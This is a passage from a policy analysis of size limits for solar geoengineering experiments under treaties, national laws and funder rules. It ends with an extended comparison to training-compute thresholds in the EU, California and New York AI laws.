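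They also expect the SRM research community to make many of these judgements and to assume that its research is worthwhile. Opponents have little reason to trust a panel chosen on that basis. With a weight limit, anyone who weighs the material gets the same result, and a team can know before applying whether its test is too large. A regulator could get both advantages by setting a fixed limit and choosing among the tests below it on merit. The National Academies' scheme already does this, since reviewers must ask whether a test below the limits addresses an open question.

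### Whether stage gates lead to deployment

Graduated review allows mid-sized tests without treating them like either a balloon flight or a deployment. But anyone who fears a slippery slope will see a planned series of larger tests as steps toward deployment.

Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* gives this fear some support. It has four phases: a review of existing knowledge, the 10-tonne releases, the 25,000-tonne test, and "Monitored cooling", in which SAI begins to cool the planet. Estimated costs rise from $70–150 million for the second phase to between $270 million and $1.14 billion for the third. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, says the plan works backward from a decision on whether the world could ever use SAI responsibly. The answer could be no, but the roadmap's diagram has no phase for abandoning the idea.

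Reflective's statements about whether experiments lead to deployment are hard to reconcile. Its leader wrote in an opinion article that outdoor research "is not a slippery slope to deployment". But Reflective also says that the aircraft, storage and ground equipment for the 25,000-tonne test would approach those needed for deployment, and that a decision to proceed would probably mean deployment was under serious consideration. The first claim is reasonable for a 10-tonne plume, but the second better describes the larger experiments that would follow.

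The larger increase in quantity also comes before the 25,000-tonne test. Going from 10 tonnes to 25,000 is a 2,500-fold increase. At Reflective's range of efficacy, cooling the planet by 0.1°C would take roughly 0.6 to 1.4 million tonnes a year, only about 24 to 57 times as much as the test. The most important decision is therefore whether to run that test. Keith and colleagues wanted politicians, rather than research managers, to decide whether to move from field research to gradual deployment. If Reflective is right about the equipment, that political decision needs to come one stage earlier, before the test.

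A gate also has to be able to stop the programme. Reflective names one result that could end its programme, a finding from the plume tests that models have overestimated how well sulphate works. This criterion would stop an ineffective technology, but not an effective one with unacceptable side effects. Reflective does want much of the research on impacts and risks finished before the larger test. A stronger safeguard would be to publish in advance which findings about ozone or rainfall would end the programme, and to give the decision to people whose funding does not depend on the next phase.

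A single fixed line avoids some of these problems because experiments stop there by default. But the National Academies' ceiling can be revised, so it also works as a gate to larger experiments. Unlike with a roadmap, though, nobody has designed, costed and scheduled those experiments. Under a roadmap, an official who refuses permission has to halt a programme that already has staff, aircraft and a timetable.

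Smith, who concedes that field tests would strengthen fears of a slippery slope, suggests that countries outside a research programme might ask for agreed ceilings on the mass and frequency of releases. A ceiling of 50 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, for example, with graduated review of smaller releases, would allow five planeloads but exclude the 25,000-tonne test. This would give opponents a far stricter limit than Parson and Keith's, but it would deny supporters the experiment that, by Reflective's estimate, could remove up to two-thirds of the uncertainty about how much cooling SAI would produce. Before raising the ceiling, governments would have to decide whether that knowledge justified building something close to a deployment system.

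## How treaties, laws and funders define permitted scale

None of the main treaties or laws that apply to SRM experiments limits their size in tonnes or W/m². Governments have instead used terms such as "small scale" and "significant", or prohibited releases of any size. The British funding agency ARIA comes closest to a numerical limit, but its rules apply only to projects it funds.

### Small-scale research under the biodiversity convention

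Almost every country except the United States belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity. In October 2010, its members adopted decision X/33, which campaigners later used against SCoPEx. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces the relevant paragraph, 8(w). It advises governments to allow no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and they have considered the risks. The exception is for "small scale scientific research studies that would be conducted in a controlled setting". To qualify, a study must also:

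- comply with Article 3 of the convention, under which countries must prevent activities they control from damaging the environment elsewhere
- be "justified by the need to gather specific scientific data"
- be "subject to a thorough prior assessment of the potential impacts on the environment".

The paragraph has little legal force. It opens with "Invites Parties and other Governments, according to national circumstances and priorities", and the invitation is only to consider the guidance. A government that ignored the guidance would not breach the decision, though the convention's own articles, including Article 3, do bind its members.

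The decision gives no number for "small scale", and a footnote is also vague about size, defining geoengineering as technologies that reduce sunlight or increase carbon storage "on a large scale that may affect biodiversity". Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2019), concludes that the decision generally does not cover the smallest experiments. A team releasing a kilogram of sulphur could therefore argue either that its test is too small to count as geoengineering or that it counts but qualifies for the exception. The team would commit itself to a prior assessment only by making the second argument.

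"Controlled setting" is just as unclear. Researchers cannot control a plume once it is drifting through the stratosphere, so a strict reading would exclude most outdoor tests, however small. But the drafters probably did not mean only laboratories, since they would then have had little reason to mention damage in other countries.

An earlier decision, from 2008, used location as well as size. It exempted small ocean fertilisation studies only "within coastal waters", and only if nobody used them to sell carbon offsets (quoted in ETC Group, 2024). Officials can check where a study takes place more easily than they can decide whether it is "small". But coastal water usually gets plenty of iron from the land, so the rule exempted experiments in the places where scientists would learn least from them.

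Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirmed paragraph 8(w) in 2012 and 2024. They had also asked governments to report what they had done to follow it, and the convention later recorded that very few replied.

### The London Protocol's refusal to set a threshold

The London Convention and the London Protocol are treaties against dumping waste at sea. Under both, putting material in the sea for a purpose other than disposal counts as dumping only if it conflicts with the treaty's aims. In 2008, the member governments agreed that ocean fertilisation conflicts with those aims unless it is legitimate scientific research. In 2010, two weeks before the biodiversity decision, they adopted a procedure for deciding which projects qualify, and exempted no projects from it.

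*Assessment Framework*, a summary by the IMO, the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaties, says the procedure applies to every experiment "regardless of size or scale". Setting a national threshold to exempt small tests would be inconsistent with the procedure, although a small test may require less information.

The procedure has four steps. Officials first decide whether the project is ocean fertilisation and has proper scientific attributes. They then assess the site, where the material will go, what it will do to marine life and how the team will manage the risks. They can declare the project legitimate research only after completing the whole assessment. Finally, the team monitors the results, which inform later decisions.

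This approach avoids arguments over what "small" means, but it would require a full procedure even for a test that releases a few grams. Its legal force is also limited, because the treaties' Intersessional Technical Working Group on Ocean Fertilization described the 2008 resolution as "non-binding", and the 2010 framework also rests on a resolution. In 2013, the protocol's members adopted an amendment that would make controls on marine geoengineering binding. Under the text published by the UK government (2014), the two resolutions remain in place until the amendment enters into force. Two-thirds of the members must accept it first, and only a handful had done so by 2025.

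Ocean fertilisation is not solar radiation modification (SRM), but the treaties that cover it, the London Convention and London Protocol, may come to matter for marine cloud brightening (MCB). In 2023, their members named MCB as one of four techniques that might need regulation and said that anything other than legitimate research should be deferred.

### What "small" permitted off Haida Gwaii

In July 2012, a company owned by the Haida village of Old Massett, on Canada's Pacific coast, ran an ocean fertilisation project funded by the village. Canada was a party to both the biodiversity convention and the London Protocol. Whether the project was small depends on the measure used. The table compares it with LOHAFEX, which Germany approved as research in 2009.

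| | Haida project | LOHAFEX |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust | 6 tonnes of iron sulphate |
| Area | 10,000 km² | About 300 km² |
| Material per km² | 10 kg | 20 kg |

The Haida project was about 17 times larger by weight and 33 times larger by area, but half as concentrated. The biodiversity decision does not specify which measure to use, so a sponsor could choose concentration and call the Haida project the smaller of the two.

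The project would have failed other conditions because it took place far outside coastal waters and its backers hoped to sell carbon credits. Russ George, the American businessman who promoted it, told The Guardian that the international moratoria were a "mythology" and did not apply.

The public learned about the project in October, about three months after the release. Canadian officials searched the company's offices the following March but had brought no charges years later. A numerical limit would have settled the argument over size, but it would have stopped the ship only if Canadian law had also required someone to check the cargo before the ship sailed.

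### Harm across borders as the ceiling

The Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of 12 former political leaders and other public figures, recommended a moratorium on deployment and on large outdoor experiments in *Reducing the Risks of Climate Overshoot* (2023). The moratorium would set the limit by harm, covering any intervention with a "risk of significant transboundary harm", whatever its purpose and whoever carries it out.

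Parson, who advised the commission's secretariat, writes in *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (Legal Planet) that the wording comes from an established principle of international law. In the *Trail Smelter* case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage that fumes from a Canadian smelter had caused in the United States. Parson describes the ceiling as quite high. Both the harm and its significance must be material, so a detectable effect is not enough, and every experiment now under discussion is many orders of magnitude too small to reach that ceiling.

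Basing the ceiling on harm keeps it from falling whenever instruments improve, but could also make it looser than Parson and Keith's, which allows at most about 250,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. A government planning to release 300,000 tonnes, as much as the Ruang eruption released, could cite that eruption's lack of measurable effect on the climate as evidence of safety. Opponents could reply that the moratorium also covers damage to ozone.

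Climate Analytics (2023), a research institute, asked whether the commission's report was a "trojan horse" for more testing and said it was unclear who would define transboundary harm. The *Response to Overshoot Commission Report*, on the Non-Use Agreement campaign's website, objects that the proposed moratorium is narrower than the biodiversity decision. Its scope is narrower, because the biodiversity decision covers activities that "may affect biodiversity" even within one country. But the commission's version would be firmer if governments wrote it into their own laws.

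The commission wanted scrutiny of experiments below the ceiling to increase with their size. Parson says the first extra duties might start where national law already requires an environmental impact assessment, usually when a project could significantly affect the environment. This trigger also requires judgement, but officials have applied it to roads and factories for decades.

The European Commission's scientific advisers also set no size limit for outdoor tests in their main recommendations of December 2024. They recommended an EU-wide moratorium on using SRM to offset warming, but accepted that research could continue if scientists conducted it responsibly. They also wanted the evidence reviewed every five to ten years. A team planning an outdoor test in Europe would still have to work out which national and EU environmental rules applied to it.

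### Bans that set the limit at zero

In 2024, Tennessee banned the intentional release of substances into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". Florida passed a similar law in 2025 that makes a violation a felony with a fine of up to $100,000. Neither law exempts small quantities or scientific research.

Both laws require proof of a release's purpose, although their limit of zero means that nobody has to weigh the material, as they would under a 1,000 kg limit. Purpose would be easy to prove against Make Sunsets, which sells its releases as cooling. The SCoPEx team could have argued that it wanted to measure how particles clump together and did not intend to affect the temperature. An MCB team trying to brighten a single cloud would find that argument much harder to make, because its immediate aim is to change how much sunlight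 the cloud reflects.

US federal law is far less restrictive. A 1971 act requires anyone who modifies the weather to report the activity to the government, but imposes no other duty. The regulations cover releases of any size that are meant to alter how the Earth or clouds exchange solar radiation.

### ARIA's 10 km and 24 hours

ARIA (2024) proposed that outdoor experiments be no more than about 10 km wide and that their effects last no more than 24 hours. It based these limits on weather rather than climate. British weather systems are about 1,000 km across, and in weather models even a very strong disturbance 10 km wide has no significant effect on a system that size. Natural chaotic processes will soon swamp a disturbance that lasts only a day. ARIA also noted that ship tracks are about 10 km wide and usually last a few hours.

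These bounds limit forcing without requiring a forecast of how clouds will respond. Suppose an experiment covers 10 km by 10 km and turns a perfectly black surface into a perfect mirror for a whole day. With average sunlight of 341 W/m²:

maximum annual global average forcing = 341 × (100 ÷ 510,000,000) × (1 ÷ 365) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ W/m²

That is less than a fifth of Parson and Keith's exemption limit. Even in the sunniest place on the longest day of the year, the figure would be less than a third of the limit. An inspector could check compliance with a map and a clock, as long as the effects stayed inside the mapped area.

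ARIA presented the 10 km figure as a suggestion, but the 24-hour rule, with its exception for reversible effects, is a formal requirement. ARIA expected the first tests to be much smaller than 10 km, perhaps a few hundred metres across for cloud brightening. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* adds that teams cannot release toxic materials.

ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* reports that, as of 2026, only one of the programme's outdoor experiments has taken place. In it, a team in northern Canada pumps seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it, starting with 0.1 km² and possibly growing to 1 km². Thicker ice lasts far longer than a day, so this test must rely on the exception for reversible effects. A British team plans to spray seawater in bursts of 5 to 10 minutes, but not before 2028. Another hopes to electrically charge a patch of fog the size of a tennis court in the winter of 2027–28.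 ARIA's stratospheric experiment will expose milligrams of mineral dust to stratospheric conditions inside a container, then recover all of it.

The table shows how the various rules would probably treat three releases discussed earlier.

| | 1 kg of sulphur | 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide | 25,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity decision | Exempt, or not covered at all | Depends on the meaning of "small scale" | Discouraged |
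| Overshoot Commission's proposed moratorium | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on who judges the risk of harm |
| Tennessee and Florida bans | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose |
| ARIA's funding rules | Probably excluded | Probably excluded | Excluded |

The 24-hour rule makes ARIA stricter than the Overshoot Commission even for a kilogram of sulphur.

### One experiment or several

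Any limit on a single experiment needs a rule for what counts as one experiment. A team could release 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in ten one-tonne flights, each within the National Academies' mass limit. ARIA's bounds have the same weakness. Six of the black-to-mirror days described above would together exceed Parson and Keith's exemption limit, even though each day's effects would disappear within 24 hours.

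Splitting projects to stay below a size limit is a familiar problem in environmental law. Ireland once required impact assessments for peat extraction and some other projects only if they covered more than a fixed area. In 1999, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had exceeded its discretion, partly because developers could avoid assessment by dividing a large project into pieces. For the same reason, a regulator of SRM experiments could add together all releases within a year that share a sponsor, a research plan or a set of instruments.

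Repetition can be legitimate, because scientists need several runs to tell an experiment's effect from chance. Most of the tests in the 2014 Harvard portfolio had four runs. ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (2025) lets the agency review a "series of linked experiments" as one proposal, so reviewers can see the total scale before the first release.

Researchers studying plumes have little reason to split a test, since ten small plumes would fade too soon to show what one large plume could. Splitting would be much more useful to someone who wanted to cool the planet, because cooling depends on the total amount in the air.

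### Tests in different countries

An aggregate limit requires adding up tests worldwide, so governments would have to tell one another what they have allowed. The biodiversity convention's experience suggests that a voluntary request would not get them to do so. A registry would work better if funders withheld money and journals refused papers until a team had entered the mass, place and date of each release. The registry would still omit companies that need neither grants nor publications.

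A team could also move to a country with weaker rules. The Overshoot Commission recommends allowing outdoor experiments only where environmental regulation is effective, but it does not say who would decide which countries qualify. Each participating government would apply the commission's proposed moratorium to its own citizens and companies wherever they worked. Florida's law applies only within the state, so a team could release its balloon in a neighbouring state, and the wind might carry the particles over Florida within hours.

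The high seas are harder to police because a ship there is mainly subject to the laws of the country where it is registered. The London Protocol partly solves this by requiring each member to apply the protocol's rules to ships and aircraft that are registered in its territory or load their material there. An SRM treaty with the same provision would let officials weigh sulphur dioxide or salt at the port or airfield, wherever the ship or aircraft was registered. This check would only partly cover MCB because a ship can take its seawater directly from the ocean.

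### Who would measure and stop a breach

For small tests, enforcement has to come before the release, because a balloon flight is over in hours and nobody can collect the particles afterwards. Officials could require a permit, inspect the payload and prosecute anyone who launched without approval. The EPA had none of these measures in place for Make Sunsets.

Marine cloud brightening (MCB) gives a regulator more time to act, because someone can switch off the sprayer and the salt soon falls out of the air. In a test lasting weeks, an independent observer on the ship could order a halt if the brightening spread beyond the agreed area.

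ARIA can enforce its limits by withholding money. Its oversight committee can send a plan back once for changes, but the chief executive makes the final decision and answers to Parliament. ARIA publishes the committee's advice and must explain any decision to reject it. In December 2025, ARIA's chief executive replied to the committee's recommendations on the Arctic ice test, which began the next month. These controls are stronger than anything in the biodiversity decision, but a company with its own investors can ignore them.

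Large breaches would be easier to detect than small ones but harder to stop. If satellites can track Reflective's 25,000-tonne test, they could also monitor compliance with high ceilings such as Parson and Keith's, which nobody could secretly exceed for long. A satellite could not distinguish a legal release of 900 kg from an illegal one of 1,100 kg, so low ceilings such as the one-tonne limit depend on inspectors.

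Only a government or a very rich company could exceed the higher ceiling, and no international body has the authority to ground their aircraft. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) noted in November that there is still no agreement on who would control the use of SRM. Other governments could protest, impose sanctions or go to an international court. Under the harm-based rule, they would have to show that the programme risked significant damage, and natural variation would make past damage hard to prove. If the country had accepted a limit in tonnes, they would need to prove only how much it had released.

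## Comparison with compute thresholds in AI regulation

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) face a problem similar to the one that the proposed limits on SRM experiments are meant to solve. They want strict rules for the few AI models that could cause a catastrophe, but they need to identify those models before anyone can test them. The EU and several US states have adopted a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The comparison with SRM does not come from the sources cited here.

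### Why regulators count training operations

An AI language model contains billions of numbers called parameters. To train it, computers process a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations.

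Developers can estimate the total before they begin. For most language models, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer would know from the plan alone that the model would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but stay below the 10²⁶ that US states use.

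Compute has also correlated with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's prediction errors. Errors shrink as compute grows, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add that companies that rent out chips can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the model, and that a threshold automatically exempts small developers because computation is expensive.

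They recommend using compute only as an initial filter, to pick out models that deserve closer examination. Tests of what those models can do should then determine which safety measures they need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position. Capability is already an imperfect guide to risk, and compute is an even less direct one, so regulators should not use compute to decide how much risk is acceptable.

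### What the laws require

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Who can change the number | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | The Commission | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Tell the government about training plans, security and test results | The commerce secretary | Revoked January 2025 |
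| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents; more for large companies | The state legislature | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, plus registration for large companies | The state legislature | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classified as a model with systemic risk. A developer can contest this with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also give a model below the threshold the same classification if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario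 Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, dates much of this European law to August 2025.

The US executive order of October 2023 was the first to use 10²⁶. It also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because even a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Morgan and Ricke had a similar reason for giving ozone its own axis in their allowed zone. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model to pass 10²⁶, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

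California's SB 53 revived the threshold of 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Any developer of a model above it must publish basic facts about the model when releasing it and report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

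New York's RAISE Act originally covered smaller models derived from large ones and counted only models that cost at least $100 million to train. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, but the act includes some stricter duties (New York State Senate, 2026). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours. Companies above the revenue limit must file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a covered model in the state, and must renew it every two years. Registration has opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

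Illinois has enacted a law with the same threshold. A draft federal bill also uses it, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would override state AI laws for three years.

### Better algorithms

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slowest rate, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when the executive order appeared would need about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, less than half the EU's threshold. The fastest rate is hard to believe over three years, since it would let a single A100 train a model with that capability in two and a half weeks. But even at the slowest rate, regulators would have to cut a threshold by two-thirds every year to keep covering models of the same capability.

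On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He credited better algorithms for much of the recent improvement. California's law does not require a report on the release of any of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP, because none of them meets its definition of a frontier model.

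In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov writes that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have exceeded 10²⁶. If they did, the company would still be a frontier developer under California law, with duties for those models only.

Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this would affect his company more than most, because he thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about two years of progress, but only seven months if it improves sixtyfold a year.

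David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP and warned that the lower number would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. McCandlish's figures, published four days later, undermine the comparison with 10²⁷ for at least one leading company. Sacks's concern about cost is more reasonable, but a revenue limit like California's could exempt small companies from the expensive duties at any compute threshold.

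A threshold can also capture too much. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, cites a projection that about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. If most of them turn out to be harmless, regulators will spend their time on models that don't need oversight. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower a threshold as algorithms improve and to raise it if evidence shows that the models it covers pose little risk.

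### Compute that the threshold misses

After the main training run, developers improve a model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. In 2024 they nevertheless wanted regulators not to count this later computation, because it usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run and many companies might modify the same model. California and New York decided to count it. That choice looks better now that reinforcement learning teaches models much of what they know about writing code and solving scientific problems.

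Models also use computation every time they answer a question, and many become more capable if they work on a problem for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none of them imposes a duty based on this computation. Two users could run the same model, one for a second and the other for a day, and get very different capabilities from it without changing its legal status.

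Distillation is harder to handle. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation. Suppose training took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the teacher and 5 × 10²⁴ for the student. The teacher exceeds every threshold in the table, but the student might not exceed any, depending on how the regulator counts. The EU's explanatory text includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so producing the teacher's answers should count, but it doesn't clearly include the computation used to train the teacher. New York's original law would have explicitly covered the student as a distilled model.

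*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker's conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she underestimates how useful a rough first filter can be. Their argument fits the EU's law, which lets the Commission add a dangerous model that the filter missed. It fits the laws in California and New York less well, because a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations falls outside their definitions however capable it is.

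### Where the two kinds of limit are alike

Both kinds of limit restrict a quantity regulators can measure instead of an effect they can't measure in advance. Regulators can weigh sulphur dioxide but have to calculate its forcing and then its effect on temperature, and they can count training operations but have to infer a model's capability and then its risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes this compromise as a normal part of regulation, and notes that risks usually vary continuously while a threshold divides them at a single point. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about as dangerous as one trained with 10.1 × 10²⁵, and 990 kg of sulphur dioxide has about the same effect as 1,010 kg.

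In both fields, people chose the number before they understood the effect. No model on the market had reached 10²⁶ operations when the White House adopted that threshold, and the Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for any of the current definitions. The National Academies' limit of 1,000 kg also rests on little calculation. A number above current practice is easy to agree on because it restricts hardly anyone at first, but for the same reason nobody has tested it.

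California's law combines a numerical threshold with a standard based on harm. The compute threshold determines which developers must look for danger, and the definition of catastrophic risk specifies which dangers they must look for. An SRM law could likewise use mass to decide which experiments need an assessment, and a standard of significant harm to decide which of those may proceed. The mass limit would then not have to account for every kind of damage.

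Both kinds of regulator also have to decide which activities to count together. A sponsor can evade a limit on single SRM experiments by splitting a large release into smaller ones. Splitting a training run into ten sessions doesn't evade a compute threshold, because the EU and the states count all the computation that goes into a model. Ten separate small models would each fall under the threshold, but together they wouldn't usually be as capable as one large model.

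In AI regulation, the loophole is that several companies can modify the same model in turn, each staying under the limit. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an EU rule makes a company responsible for a modified model with systemic risk if the modification uses more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Three companies could each add 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without exceeding that limit, although together they would add 9 × 10²⁴, close to the full 10²⁵. A regulator could close the loophole by counting successive modifications together, much as an SRM regulator could add up releases that share a research plan.

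None of the AI laws has an aggregate limit. They would treat each of a hundred models trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP as if it were the only one, even if the hundred together had a far larger effect on society. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to cover widely used models. That measure is closer to the aggregate SRM limit than any based on training compute alone, because it would rise with a model's total use.

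Rule-makers in both fields expect to revise their numbers, but in different ways. The EU act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls 10²⁵ an "initial threshold" that should change with algorithms and hardware. The act lets the Commission amend the threshold without a new law. After the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI app attracted attention in January 2025, Pinsent Masons reported that policymakers were considering a change, but the official text of July 2026 still has the original number.

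California made revision harder. An early version of its bill let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced this power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the California State Assembly. The first are due by 1 January 2027, and the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comments until June. The law requires the department to consider whether developers can apply a definition before training and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour compute over tests of the finished model, even if the tests would predict harm better.

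The National Academies suggested reviewing their SRM limits after five years. That interval would be far too long for AI, because at the slowest rate of improvement cited above, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 240 in that time.

### Where the comparison fails

A tonne of sulphur dioxide released in the same way will have about the same effect in 2036 as it has today, although scientists may revise their estimate of that effect, perhaps by a lot. Physics also limits the sunlight its droplets can reflect to at most about 140 times what climate models predict. AI algorithms improving threefold a year would exceed a 140-fold gain in less than five years, and no known law limits them to that gain.

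New materials weaken this contrast but don't remove it. An engineered particle that cooled more per kilogram than sulphate would be the SRM equivalent of a better algorithm, but a regulator could apply a mass limit only to named materials and require a separate assessment for anything else. An AI regulator has no comparable list of training methods, because developers keep many of them secret and change them constantly.

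Unlike the sulphate released in an SRM test, a trained AI model can also be improved later. It can last indefinitely, and its owner or anyone else with a copy can fine-tune it, give it more computing time per query or connect it to new tools. Nobody can make sulphate reflect more light once it is in the stratosphere, and most of it falls out within a year or two. A size limit on an SRM test therefore covers nearly all the physical effect the test will ever have, whereas a compute threshold applies to a model before these later improvements.

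AI regulators, on the other hand, can check whether their presumption about a model is right. A developer whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP can test it for the ability to write malicious software or help with weapons, and use the results to argue that the presumption was wrong. The tests are imperfect, but they measure something close to the effect of concern, whereas the global effect of a small SRM test is too small to measure. The compute threshold can therefore be the first step of an investigation.

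Limits are easier to enforce for AI at present, though perhaps not for long. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of money, so only a few companies can do it, whereas anyone with a weather balloon and a cylinder of gas can put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. However, the amount of gas is easier to verify, because regulators can weigh a cylinder, while AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. *The Closing Window* warns that better algorithms could eventually let people train dangerous models on small clusters of chips that no one monitors, and that compute limits would stop working altogether if a single consumer chip were enough.

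The legal consequences differ most. The compute thresholds in force trigger duties, and a company that carries them out may train a model of any size. New York comes nearest to a prohibition, but its law requires large developers to file a statement and pay a fee rather than obtain approval for each model. By contrast, Parson and Keith and the National Academies proposed ceilings for SRM experiments.

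Setting the number too low therefore has different consequences for AI and SRM. If an AI trigger is too low, developers do unnecessary paperwork and testing. If an SRM ceiling is too low, scientists cannot run the experiments that might have shown that it was too low. This is a reason to set AI triggers cautiously low and accept some false alarms, as the EU does by letting developers contest the presumption. It is not a reason to set a low ceiling on SRM research, though it would support a low exemption limit if larger tests were reviewed instead of automatically banned.

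*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps on developers' compute would greatly slow the discovery of better algorithms. Under a looser cap, developers could train steadily more capable models for years without exceeding it. Parson and Keith's ceiling avoids this problem because it limits forcing, so experiments using a more efficient particle could release less of it.

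The closest AI equivalent to a forcing limit would be a limit on something that tracks capability more closely than compute does. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Companies would therefore advance in stages, much as in the graduated plans for SRM experiments, though the limits would be voluntary.

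Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a limit on loss would stay useful longer than a limit on FLOP. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning. A company could stop at the agreed loss and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at writing code. Similarly, an SRM team could obey a forcing limit while releasing a particle that destroys ozone.
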